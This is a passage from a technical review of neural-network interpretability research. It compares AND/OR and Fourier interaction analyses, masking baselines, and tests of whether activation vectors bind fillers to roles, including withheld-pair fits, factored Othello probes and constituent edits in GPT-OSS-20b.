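Zhang and colleagues regard AND and OR interactions as inference patterns that the network itself encodes, but they measure how a score changes when they hide parts of the input. The exact match between effects and scores isn't evidence that the network encodes these patterns, because it holds for any function. Only the sparsity and recurrence of the interactions could provide that evidence.

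*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to an image classifier's training data, treating each of the 50,000 training images as a variable. Masking an image meant training a classifier without it, and the analysis used results from 300,000 classifiers, each trained on half the images. The score was how strongly the trained classifier preferred the correct label for one test image. The analysis found groups of very similar training images whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences. These interactions are real, but it would be odd to say that the training process contains a symbol for such a group.

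Li and Zhang's noise experiments partly answer this worry by showing that recurrence depends on what a network has learned. But if a network produces similar tables of masked scores for two photographs, the AND effects will be similar, and so will the coefficients from any other fixed way of breaking up the tables. Recurrence is therefore weak evidence that AND patterns are the right units.

### One function in two bases

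A scheme for breaking up a table of scores uses a fixed set of building blocks, called a basis. The blocks in the Harsanyi basis are AND patterns. A group at UC Berkeley, which includes Butler and Kang, prefers the Fourier basis, where the blocks are parity (XOR) patterns. Each block equals 1 if an even number of its variables are visible and −1 if the number is odd. The coefficient of the block for a set T is

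F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S), summed over every set S of visible variables,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of variables in T that are visible.

Suppose a score depends on three words, and is 1 when an even number of them are visible and −1 when the number is odd. This is exactly one Fourier block. The Harsanyi formula gives −1 − 1 = −2 for each single word, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for each pair and −8 for all three, plus a constant of 1. For a score that is 1 only when all three words are visible, the situation is reversed:

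| Score | Non-zero Harsanyi coefficients | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of three words | eight, with sizes 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 8 | one, with size 1 |
| AND of three words | one, with size 1 | eight, each with size 1/8 |

With ten words, parity has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Harsanyi coefficients, of which 386 would pass the usual 5% threshold for salience. Allowing OR patterns helps only a little. For three words, it lowers the smallest possible total of absolute effects from 26 to 14. One description with that total has three AND pairs, each with an effect of 2, an AND triple with an effect of −6, and an OR triple with an effect of −2.

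Trained networks can be sparse in both bases because most of their interactions are of low order. An AND of two words needs four Fourier coefficients, while an AND of ten needs 1,024. But the two bases can rank the same patterns differently. In the "green hand" example, the Fourier coefficients are −0.40 for "green", −0.35 for "hand" and 0.30 for the pair, with a constant of 0.45. The single words have negative coefficients because their blocks equal −1 when the word is visible. The pair has the largest of the three AND effects, six times that of "green", but its Fourier coefficient is the smallest of the three in magnitude. Both descriptions reproduce all four scores exactly.

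One argument for AND patterns is that they match what people mean by a pattern being present. An AND pattern contributes nothing until all its parts are visible, while a parity block always contributes something, even when the input is fully masked.

The Berkeley group's own results also give AND patterns some support. Butler and colleagues listed the sets of variables with the largest Fourier coefficients for film reviews and captioned images. They dropped one variable at a time from each set and checked whether the smaller sets were also on the list. On average, more than 80% were. Unlike a pure parity pattern, AND patterns would produce this hierarchy, since a three-way AND has equal coefficients for all its subsets.

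The 80% is partly automatic, because a single variable passes the check whenever the constant is on the list. A graded network could also produce the hierarchy. If its score rises smoothly with a weighted sum of the words and then levels off, the words with the largest weights will tend to have large coefficients both alone and together. So the hierarchy is better evidence against parity patterns than for discrete AND patterns.

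### What counts as absent

The effects also depend on the baseline values that replace masked variables. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) notes that all explanation methods based on removing features are sensitive to this choice. It justifies using a fixed average value for its images by arguing that nearby features are roughly independent, which is seldom true of words in a sentence.

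Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, worked out what a wrong baseline does. Suppose a network computes w(p − 2)(q − 3) from two inputs, p = 3 and q = 4. The correct baselines are 2 and 3, because replacing either input with its baseline makes the score zero. The network then has one AND pattern, with an effect of w. If a researcher uses 1 as the baseline for both inputs, the scores change:

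| Visible inputs | Score | Harsanyi effect |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2w | 2w |
| p | −2w | −4w |
| q | −w | −3w |
| both | w | 6w |

One pattern has become four, counting the constant. For products of this kind, Ren and colleagues proved that m wrong baselines can turn one pattern into as many as 2^m. If "raining cats and dogs" were a single four-word pattern of this type, four wrong baselines could produce 16 terms: a constant, four single words, six pairs, four triples and the original pattern. The extra terms all have lower order than the original. Low-order interactions also recur most reliably, so some of them may be fragments of a larger pattern that masking did not completely remove.

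Ren and colleagues also compared baselines by how much interaction effect remained or newly appeared after masking, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, the average value scored 0.30 and zero scored 1.17. On small colour photographs, zero did better, scoring 0.66 against 0.80 for the average. Li and Zhang used averages for faces and birds, and zero for their handwritten 3s. Zero was the worst of the five options for handwritten digits on this measure.

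Baselines learned by the researchers' own method did best on both datasets, at 0.22 and 0.12. The method assumes that the best baseline gives the simplest explanation, because wrong baselines increase the number of patterns. This is reasonable if the network consists of such products. But the method would also return the simplest available description of a network that doesn't, so the sparsity it finds is not independent evidence that the network is built this way.

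In a separate check, Ren and colleagues found that white noise triggered far fewer salient patterns than normal images, so the patterns depend on an image's content and don't come from the formula alone.

### Which variables to use

The researchers also have to decide what counts as one variable. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) acknowledges that no universally accepted division exists. "Raining" could be one variable or two ("rain" and "-ing"), and an image could be divided into pixels or larger regions. If "green hand" is treated as a single variable, the second-order effect of 1.2 becomes part of a first-order effect of 1.5. The order of an interaction therefore depends partly on how the researchers divided the input.

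The division also affects how much credit a group of variables gets. Suppose a network has three interactions, among variables {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, each with an effect of 1.2. Dividing each effect equally among its members gives variable 1 a Shapley value of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and variable 2 a value of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3, for a total of 2.2. Zheng and colleagues define the credit for variables 1 and 2 as a group by counting only their shares of interactions that contain both, which gives 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. The difference of 0.4 is variable 2's share of {2, 3, 4}, which is left out because that interaction doesn't contain variable 1.

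They argue that such conflicts are unavoidable and propose three measures of whether a group of variables forms a faithful unit. In tests on text, images and the game of Go, they found that the results agreed with human intuition. The measures would help a researcher choose variables, but agreement with intuition shows that a description is easy to interpret, not that the network uses those units.

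The choice matters most for the evidence on recurrence, which relied on parts that people marked in every photograph. The researchers supplied the discrete units, and the network determined only how those units combined.

### How much the fit contributes

The group's fitting procedure also favours short lists. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compared their optimised interactions with those from the plain Harsanyi formula, which has nothing to adjust. The optimised interactions were sparser and generalised better across networks. The networks didn't change, so the improvement came from the method.

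The combined model has twice as many possible effects as scores to match, so the fit always has some freedom to choose a shorter list. But random scores would generally need far more than 80 effects, so a list that short reflects something about the network. Running the same fit on an untrained network would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

### Longer inputs and another basis

The Berkeley group's studies avoid some of these choices. They divide text into ordinary words or sentences instead of hand-picked phrases, and Kang measured sparsity with the plain Harsanyi formula.

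Kang's main example is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", which a BERT model classified. "Never" and "fails" each have a strong negative effect on their own, but their pair has a strong positive effect. The whole sentence scored 0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

For inputs with about 20 variables, Kang needed up to a few thousand AND effects, mostly of low order, to bring R² close to 1. That is well under 1% of the million or so possible effects. Zhang and colleagues reached an R² of 0.997 with only 100 interactions, but their inputs had ten variables, and they also used OR patterns and a fit that rewards sparsity, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. One of Kang's three examples was a set of decision trees for diagnosing breast cancer, rather than a neural network, and its effects were sparse too.

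Noise made Kang's faster method fail in practice, according to *SPEX*. The Fourier-based replacement borrows a technique for correcting errors in digital messages:

1. It chooses groups of masks so that the coefficients add up in 256 bins. If there are few large coefficients, many bins will contain just one.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain variables switched between masked and visible. Each switch keeps or reverses the sign of a bin, depending on which variables its large coefficient involves.
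3. It decodes the pattern of signs to identify those variables, even if noise has corrupted some of the signs.
4. It subtracts that coefficient from the other bins where it appears, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, and continues.

The method works with more than 1,000 variables, but its fit gets worse as inputs get longer. For film reviews and a small language model called DistilBERT, the average results were:

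| Words in the review | Fourier coefficients found | R² | R² of a model without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Interactions clearly improve the description, and for the longer reviews it used fewer coefficients than there were words. But for the shortest reviews, the perfect fit used an average of 37% of all possible coefficients. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered reading-comprehension questions that required steps such as counting and sorting, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, so the description left a third to a half of the variation unexplained. The search used only tens of thousands of masks per input and may have missed some interactions, so these R² values are a lower limit on how well a sparse description could do.

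Butler and colleagues' method needs about a tenth as many runs for the same accuracy. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked inputs, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. For film reviews and captioned images, keeping about 200 coefficients was as accurate as keeping them all. But in simulations, the trees did badly when five-variable patterns appeared without their smaller subsets, so the method could miss such patterns in a real model.

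Interactions can also help predict what a model will do. *SPEX* describes a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The interactions showed that many words in the problem's last sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer. That sentence mentions that pulling the lever might cause physical strain, which is another reason not to pull it, but deleting it raised the accuracy to 20.8%. The interactions correctly described how the output depends on the words, though they did not describe how the model produces it.

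### Patterns without a location

Interactions have no particular location inside the network. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because, in their view, interactions transfer better than neurons do. But for a researcher who wants to know which parts of a network carry out a computation, interactions without a location do not identify the mechanism.

Two small networks illustrate both positions. Let g and h be 1 when "green" and "hand" are visible and 0 when they are masked. Both networks start with 0.2g + 0.1h. One adds 1.2 × max(0, g + h − 1), using a unit that is active only when both words are visible. The other adds 0.3(g + h)² − 0.3(g − h)², using two squaring units. Both added terms equal 1.2 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise.

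The networks have the same four scores, so they have the same interactions. In this sense, the "green hand" pattern transfers between them, although they share no corresponding unit. But only the first network has an internal part that corresponds to the pattern. Removing its special unit deletes only the pair's effect, while removing either squaring unit from the second network halves the pair's effect and changes both single-word effects by 0.3.

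The comparison with neurons also favours interactions from the start, because an interaction between the left eye and the nose has an obvious counterpart in any other network given the same face, while a neuron doesn't. Li and Zhang mention that researchers can't directly align the internal features of different networks. Other descriptions of outputs, such as Shapley values, have the same advantage as interactions, so finding that interactions transfer doesn't show that they are more fundamental to how a network works.

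Zhang and colleagues concede that AND–OR interactions are "not the only possible representation of the inference patterns". They describe their method as projecting a network's true inference patterns onto the space of interactions. Such a projection can preserve much about the network, but it would exist even if the network's true patterns were graded.

Members of the same group have built networks whose interactions are located in specific internal units. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed *HarsanyiNet* to calculate exact Shapley values in a single run. Each of its internal units depends on one particular set of input variables and becomes zero if any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units, so the effect of an interaction is the total contribution of the units assigned to that set. Ordinary networks aren't constrained in this way, and their sparse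 interactions don't imply that they contain such units.

Researchers can also apply the mathematics of interactions to a network's components. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as variables. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They used the resulting interactions to decide which heads to remove. On the remaining questions, the reduced model was more accurate than one chosen by treating each head's effect as independent. In deeper layers, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

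This shows which heads depend on each other for the model's accuracy, but not what they compute or whether any of them carry a particular pattern of words. To connect the two levels, researchers could switch off heads while masking words. If "green hand" has its own mechanism, switching off some set of heads should eliminate the pair's effect and leave the effects of the single words unchanged.

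## Can experiments tell bound structure from a list of linear features?

A linear probe detects "cats is the subject" by taking the dot product of an activation vector with one direction. The probe can succeed whether the network uses an atomic code or a bound code. In an atomic code, "cats-as-subject" is one entry in a long list, and its vector has no particular relation to the vectors for "cats-as-object" or "dogs-as-subject". In a bound code, "cats" and the subject role each have their own vector, and there is a single way of combining them.

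Both codes also solve the binding problem, because "cats-as-subject" plus "dogs-as-object" is a different sum from "dogs-as-subject" plus "cats-as-object". They make different predictions for pairs the researcher has not yet measured.

### What each account predicts for a missing pair

Suppose the vectors are those of the earlier worked example, and a researcher has measured three of the four pairs. Each matrix appears by rows:

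| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | (8, 4), (2, 1) | (4, 4), (1, 1) |
| "cats" | not measured | (1, 1), (3, 3) |

If the code is bound, the three known matrices determine the fourth. Taking the object role as (1, 1), the object column gives (4, 1) for "dogs" and (1, 3) for "cats". The subject role must then be (2, 1), so the matrix for "cats" as subject must be (2, 1), (6, 3). If the code is atomic, the missing matrix could contain any four numbers.

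Fitting a tensor product representation (TPR) to the measured pairs doesn't show whether the network uses bound structure or a plain list, because a TPR can represent both. Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Each pair's matrix then has a single 1, in a different cell for each pair, so the map W can assign each pair an unrelated vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that this is possible whenever the filler vectors have at least as many numbers as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles. Their fits to lists of nouns met this condition, with filler vectors of 300 numbers for 300 nouns.

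### Withholding pairs from the fit

McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated their DISCOVER experiments but left certain pairs out of the fitting. For the letter networks, the fitting data never had A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. The researchers then gave the network's decoder fitted vectors for lists that contained these pairs. The network had trained on all the pairs, so the test measures how regular its code is, not whether it can handle new combinations.

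The decoder might get some of these lists right by elimination. Take the list A M C D Q W, where the pairs A-first, C-third and D-fourth were withheld from the fit. Suppose the fitted vector places M, Q and W correctly and reveals which other letters are present, but not where they go. Those three letters can fill the three empty places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right 1/6 of the time. With n withheld pairs, the chance level is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs, about 17% for three and 4% for four. For one pair it is 100%, so a list with a single withheld pair is no test by this standard.

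This level favors the atomic account, because if "C in third place" had its own unrelated vector, a fit made without that pair could not detect that C was in the list.

To check the method, the researchers built two networks whose codes they knew. In the TPR network, the encoder computed a TPR. In the atomic network, it added up a separate random vector for each pair. They trained only the decoders, since training an encoder can push even a plain list of vectors towards a regular arrangement. Both networks copied lists with over 99% accuracy. When the fitting included every pair, DISCOVER worked well on both, which confirms that its ordinary scores can't show binding. When the researchers withheld pairs from the fitting, it still worked on the TPR network but failed completely on the atomic one.

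The test also needed a penalty that pushes the fit to leave some dimensions of the filler and role vectors unused, which makes it harder to store a list. In tuning runs on three language models, with five withheld pairs, the accuracy for full-stop vectors was 0.00 without the penalty and 0.86 to 0.90 with it, where chance is below 0.01. So the unpenalised fit had matched the known pairs without finding anything that carried over to new ones. The penalty can't have created the regularity by itself, because the fit had to predict the effect of vectors not used in fitting, and the tuning pairs differed from those in the final test.

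### Results for each type of network

| Vectors | Pairs withheld for the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter networks (four architectures, three tasks) | A, C, D and F in one position each | well above chance for larger numbers of withheld pairs in 11 of 12 combinations |
| Full stops after lists of five nouns | ten nouns for each position | well above chance in every language model |
| Full stops after sentences with two clauses | ten nouns for each of the four noun positions | well above chance in every language model |
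| GPT-OSS-20b on syllogisms, code and three language tasks | a few nouns or letters for each position | well above chance for larger numbers of withheld pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic | two digits for each of the three numbers | not clearly above chance |

The full-stop results had exceptions in the first layer, where accuracy was sometimes at or below chance. Some of the letter networks also varied a lot between runs.

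The ordinary transformer trained on interleaving was the exception among the letter networks. The same combination of network and task had scored 1.0 in tuning, when the withheld letters were B and E, so the failure may involve particular letters or positions rather than the whole code.

Arithmetic failed in tuning too. With two withheld pairs, its accuracy was 0.08 without the penalty and 0.43 with it, against a chance level of 0.5. Syllogisms reached 0.94 in the same kind of run, and the other four tasks reached 1.00. Arithmetic may have failed because there are only ten digits, which gives the fit few examples for learning how fillers and roles combine, or because the model codes a number differently in different positions. The earlier result, in which a fitted TPR replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors in arithmetic with little loss of accuracy, is compatible with either explanation, so it isn't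 evidence of binding in that task.

The positive results rule out a code in which every pair has an unrelated vector, but they don't show that the code is an exact product of fillers and roles. A decoder trained on real vectors can turn a roughly correct vector into exactly the right word, so a rough regularity may be enough to produce these results. McCoy and colleagues also allow that networks may use bound pairs "in addition to" atomic concepts.

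The ordinary letter transformers are also weaker evidence because each of their vectors may hold only one letter, in which case the network can add a position vector to the letter's vector. This additive code would pass the test because it is a special case of the fitted formula (with a 1 appended to every filler and role vector, the product contains both original vectors). It would not record which letter goes with which position in a vector that has to hold several pairs, so the full-stop vectors are better evidence of binding.

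Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller test on recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. They withheld one number at each position and tested on lists with at least one of these withheld number-position pairs. The decoder's average accuracy was 94.0%, which is about chance level if the lists were otherwise random. In that case, about 88% of the lists had only one withheld pair, and the 1/n! rule gives a chance level of about 94%. The simplest recurrent networks scored above this, at 100%, while one type of gated network scored below it (82% for copying and 91% for reversing).

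Their measure of fit is more convincing. R², the proportion of the variation in the vectors that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.95 on ordinary test lists and 0.93 on lists with withheld pairs. If the six positions contribute equally, an atomic code would have failed to reproduce at least about a sixth of the variation. The researchers also tested three embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector, usually for search. When they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

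### A factored probe for the Othello board

The Othello study by Lee and colleagues approaches the question from the side of the probes. An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each square and state, such as "C5 holds an opponent's piece". Their factored probe turns the activation vector into a binding matrix B and computes the score for square s and state c as

score = r_s · B f_c,

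where r_s is the vector for the square and f_c is the vector for the state, which Lee and colleagues call its colour. With square vectors of 52 numbers, this probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters.

If the square vectors have 64 numbers, the factored probe can give each square its own dimensions, so it is just the linear probes in another form. Lee and colleagues found that the two probes' directions were almost identical in that case. The smaller factored probe has to share dimensions among squares, but its directions were still close to those of the independently trained linear probes.

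To test whether the linear probes contain ordinary redundancy that any compression method would find, the researchers compressed them with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique that assumes nothing about squares or states. At the size of the factored probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 1.5 times as many parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because the researchers trained it at its final size but made the compressed probes by cutting down finished ones. Training an ordinary low-rank probe at the same size would be a fairer test.

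Another baseline is more damaging to the argument from accuracy. The researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial ones. They gave each square-state pair its own random vector and added up the 64 vectors for each board. The factored probe was also 99% accurate on these activations, even though they are an atomic code by construction. Its success on OthelloGPT therefore can't show that the network binds squares to states.

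The arrangement of the squares' vectors is better evidence. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board, a much larger share than in either of two baselines. The row and column distances between two squares also predicted the similarity of their vectors better in OthelloGPT (R² = 0.54) than in the random code (0.24) or a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen pieces (0.03). The statistics of real games therefore explain some of the arrangement, but far from all of it.

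The directions for neighbouring squares have something in common, which counts against a list of unrelated directions. Binding also requires "opponent" to make the same contribution in every square, so this isn't quite evidence for it. In a withheld-pair test, a researcher could check that directly by training the probe without any board in which C5 holds an opponent's piece, then seeing whether the probe can still read that state. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a TPR.

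### Deriving probes and other tools from one formula

Zhang and McCoy make a broader case for binding, arguing that if activation vectors are TPRs, several standard interpretability methods should work, and researchers should be able to build them from the fitted formula without training.

For a linear probe, the derivation has three steps:

1. Undo the map W and the constant b to recover the TPR matrix from the activation vector.
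2. Multiply the matrix by the unbinding vector for the role of interest, which gives an estimate of the filler.
3. Take the dot product of this estimate with every filler vector and choose the filler with the highest score.

In the worked example, the unbinding vector for subjects, (1, −1), recovers (1, 3) from the matrix for "cats chase dogs". Its dot product with "cats" is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and with "dogs" is 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, so the probe outputs "cats". For "dogs chase cats", the scores are 7 and 17, so the probe outputs "dogs".

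Every step is linear, so together they make an ordinary linear probe with

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b.

F lists the filler vectors, u is the unbinding vector, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. In the example, the probe's weights for "cats-as-subject" are (1, −1) and (3, −3), the outer product of (1, 3) and (1, −1). Someone who trained the probe in the usual way would see only the four weights, not the two vectors that produce them.

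To test the derivation on language, Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The fitted TPRs had R² values of 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for full-stop vectors in three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit was worse for the language models because their full-stop vectors weren't trained to represent sentences. The table compares some of the resulting probes, and some from the number-list networks, with probes trained in the usual way.

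| Network and target | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT, object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| GRU that reverses lists, first number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM that reverses lists, first number | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM that copies lists, fifth number | 85.1% | 71.7% |

The constructed probes are usually slightly worse than the trained probes, and they tend to do poorly in the same cases. In two rows the constructed probe is better, very slightly for EmbeddingGemma and by almost ten points for the LSTM that reverses lists. Both kinds of probe are linear, so the LSTM's trained probe could have done as well, and its training probably stopped too early.

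The derivations for the other methods are similar:

- Analogies. The vector for "the lawyer will help the student" minus the vector for "the doctor will help the student" should be the bound difference between "lawyer" and "doctor" as subjects. Adding this difference to another sentence about a doctor should turn it into one about a lawyer. Differences computed from the fitted formula did as well as or better than differences between real vectors.
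- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Zhang and McCoy built an SAE with one feature for each pair, such as "linguist-as-subject". It reproduced 92–99% of the variation, and a feature was stronger in a sentence with its pair than in one without it 95–100% of the time. For ordinary SAEs, trained without labels, the second figure was 73–98%.
- Activation patching. The prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" normally leads to "actor". Copying activations from a prompt about a linguist can change the answer. Adding the difference predicted by the formula had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of at least 0.999 across layers and positions.

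These results show that one fitted formula can replace several separately trained tools. But they don't favour binding over an atomic list, because every derivation also works if "linguist-as-subject" has its own unrelated vector. In the analogy, for example, the vectors for the shared words cancel whether or not "lawyer" as subject has anything in common with "lawyer" as object. The fits also used filler vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words, and role vectors of four numbers for three roles, so they were large enough to store such a list.

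Zhang and McCoy suggest that the probes for different roles may use shared filler vectors. To test this, they could fit the formula without "linguist" as an object, construct the object probe from it, and check whether the probe detects a linguist in that position.

In the language models, the constructed SAEs reproduced 98–99% of the variation, although the TPRs they came from reproduced at most 74%. This is probably because an SAE computes a graded strength for each feature from the real vector, while the fitted TPR treats each pair as either present or absent. The SAEs' high scores therefore don't mean that the TPR formula accounts for nearly all of the vector.

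### Is the linear account refuted or absorbed?

The answer depends on which linear account one has in mind, since the same phrase covers at least these codes:

| Code for "cats chase dogs" | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One vector per word, with no positions | Fails, because the networks distinguish word orders |
| One vector per pair, all unrelated | Fails the withheld-pair test for most of the vectors examined |
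| One vector per pair, built from shared word and role vectors | Passes the test for most of the vectors examined |

The last of these is a TPR, which is still a sum of vectors. Distributing W over the sum gives W(f_1 ⊗ r_1) + W(f_2 ⊗ r_2) + … + b, with one term for each pair. The evidence is therefore consistent with the general form of the linear representation hypothesis, that a network adds up the vectors of the things it represents, but it adds a constraint on how those vectors relate to one another. Zhang and McCoy similarly describe TPRs as including the linear hypothesis and adding structure to it.

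They also argue that TPRs explain something the linear hypothesis can't. Linear probes failed to recover some numbers from their gated recurrent networks, yet the decoders worked almost perfectly when given fitted TPR vectors. This is a good argument against assuming that a linear probe can read everything a network represents, but a weaker one against the idea that the vector is a sum. Atomic pair vectors added together can also overlap too much for a linear probe to separate, while a nonlinear decoder can still read them.

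The two accounts also differ by degree. With filler and role vectors of unlimited size, a TPR can express any sum of pair vectors, including a list with no regularity. Fitting a TPR to a network is therefore informative only when the vectors are small enough that different pairs must share parts. One could measure how bound a code is by shrinking the filler and role vectors until the fit no longer predicts withheld pairs. A code that needed only a few dimensions for thousands of pairs would be strongly bound, and it would be closer to a list as the number of dimensions approached the number of pairs.

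The dispute about symbols depends more on whether vectors share parts than on whether they are sums. A direction for "cats-as-subject" can recur in many sentences, but not in those where cats are the object. If its vector contains the same "cats" part as the vector for "cats-as-object", then the representation of the word recurs across roles as well. The withheld-pair tests are the best evidence so far that many activation vectors share parts in this way, though only for short lists, fixed sentence patterns and small programs, and not for arithmetic.

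## Does the network use the structure that is found?

The studies of linear probes showed that an activation vector can contain information that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") and has one extra unit added to one of its layers. The unit is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, so a probe could read the subject's gender from it perfectly. But the unit has no outgoing connections, so changing it would never change the output.

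Ordinary networks are not designed with such a unit, but their layers can pass on information that later layers ignore. When McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's input vectors with fitted ones, the model had to use them, but the experiment tested the whole formula at once. If the model uses "spy as subject" as a constituent, changing only that constituent should change the answer to match.

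### Editing one constituent

Because a TPR has one term per role-filler pair, a researcher can exchange one term for another:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r).

Here h is the network's own vector, and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. The researcher replaces h with h′ and runs the rest of the network. To move a filler to a new position, the researcher keeps f and changes r.

In the earlier example, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" had rows (6, 5) and (7, 4). Subtracting the matrix for "cats" as subject, with rows (2, 1) and (6, 3), and adding the matrix for "dogs" as subject, with rows (8, 4) and (2, 1), gives a matrix with rows (12, 8) and (3, 2). This is the matrix for "dogs chase dogs".

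Soulos and others introduced this method in 2020 and called it constituent surgery. The edit generally changes every number in the vector, but it leaves in place whatever the fitted formula fails to capture. If that remainder also held the old word in a form the network relied on, the edit would fail, so in this respect it is a harder test than replacing the whole vector.

### Edits in letter networks and in GPT-OSS-20b

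McCoy and colleagues first edited the networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters. For example, if a reversing network receives W X C and the edit changes the C to D, the output should be D X W. The edits almost always worked in all three architectures that encode the list as a single vector. The researchers left out the ordinary transformer because each of its vectors seems to hold only one letter, so an edit would overwrite everything in it.

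Edits to the full-stop vectors of seven language models were nearly as accurate as the separately trained decoders were on unedited vectors. However, this is weak evidence about what the language models themselves use.

GPT-OSS-20b needs more extensive edits, because each token's vector is supposed to hold that token and all the earlier ones. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers edit the vectors for "spy" and for every later token, in every layer. They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Some of the results were:

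| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number (3 becomes 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer should go from −14 to −34) | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Change a letter in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective ("stopped the polite tourists" becomes "the polite economists stopped") | 0.980 |
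| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

The last three edits come from the task of changing a sentence from past to present tense. Moving a relative clause means editing many pairs, and it can also change one verb in the answer from singular to plural. The model made that change, so it seems to have computed its answer from the edited structure and not just copied the words in a new order.

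Most of the figures in the table are above the overall average, so some other kinds of edit must have been less accurate. Part of the shortfall may come from ordinary mistakes, which the unedited model also makes, especially on syllogisms.

The position information that the researchers edited must have been learned rather than built in, because GPT-OSS-20b brings in position only when its attention heads compare queries with keys. Some other transformers instead add a position vector to each token's vector at the input.

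However, unlike the withheld-pair tests, the edits don't show whether pairs share parts, because they would work just as well if every pair had its own unrelated vector. To test both whether pairs share parts and whether the network uses them, researchers could fit the formula without "astronaut" as a subject, then use it to edit a pair with that subject into a sentence.

### Local and complete edits

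McCoy and colleagues repeated the GPT-OSS-20b experiments but edited only the vectors of the token in question, not those of later tokens. Accuracy stayed almost as high as before when the edit replaced one filler with another, such as one noun with another noun, but dropped substantially when it changed a role, such as moving an adjective from the object to the subject.

This suggests that the model looks up a word's identity mainly at that word's own token, while information about the sentence's structure is spread over many tokens. Later tokens contain traces of earlier words, but the model seems to use those traces mostly for structure. So a researcher who edited a single token and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use an adjective's position.

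### Sentence structure or word order

Roles based on word order had fitted GPT-OSS-20b's vectors nearly as well as grammatical roles in the language tasks. The successful edits might therefore have moved an adjective to a different place in the word sequence without affecting any grammatical structure. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that are the same in terms of word order but different in terms of grammar:

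- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. But in the first it moves out of a phrase describing the subject and into the object, while in the second it moves out of the object and into a phrase describing the object. The researchers then applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence. If the edits encoded only word order, they would be interchangeable.

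| Sentences | Own edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, both tasks | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Relative clauses, passive task, adjective moves later | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Relative clauses, passive task, adjective moves earlier | 1.00 | 0.07–0.53 |
| Relative clauses, tense task, adjective moves later | 0.98–1.00 | 0.04–0.38 |
| Relative clauses, tense task, adjective moves earlier | 0.98–1.00 | 0.39–0.61 |

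For prepositional phrases, the wrong edit almost never worked, so the model must be using something closer to grammatical position. The results for relative clauses are mixed. In one case the wrong edit succeeded 61% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the edit carries some information about word order. The model may well use both word order and something like grammatical position.

### Patching, steering and distributed alignment search

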